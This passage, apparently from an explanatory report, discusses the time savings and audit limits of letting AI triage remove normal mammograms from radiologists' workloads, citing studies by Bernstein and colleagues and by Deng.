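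Avoiding recalls could save more time than avoiding readings. Skipping 41,127 mammograms would save about 450 hours at the German mean of 39 seconds for a mammogram tagged "normal". Radiologists had recalled 2,444 healthy women from this group, and avoiding those recalls would save more than 2,400 hours at the Norwegian estimate of an hour each. The comparison is rough because it mixes figures from three countries.

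Bernstein and colleagues used past decisions and Deng used past payments, so neither study could show how reviewers would respond to the new arrangement. Bernstein and colleagues call for trials in which radiologists read the same images with and without removal at different thresholds.

A clinic that removed cases could still audit some of them, but the radiologists doing the audit would be prone to the same errors as in ordinary reading. At the 0.05 threshold, a random tenth of the removed mammograms would contain about five cancers. Radiologists originally missed 19 of the 49 cancers among all the removed mammograms, so they would probably find only three of the five.
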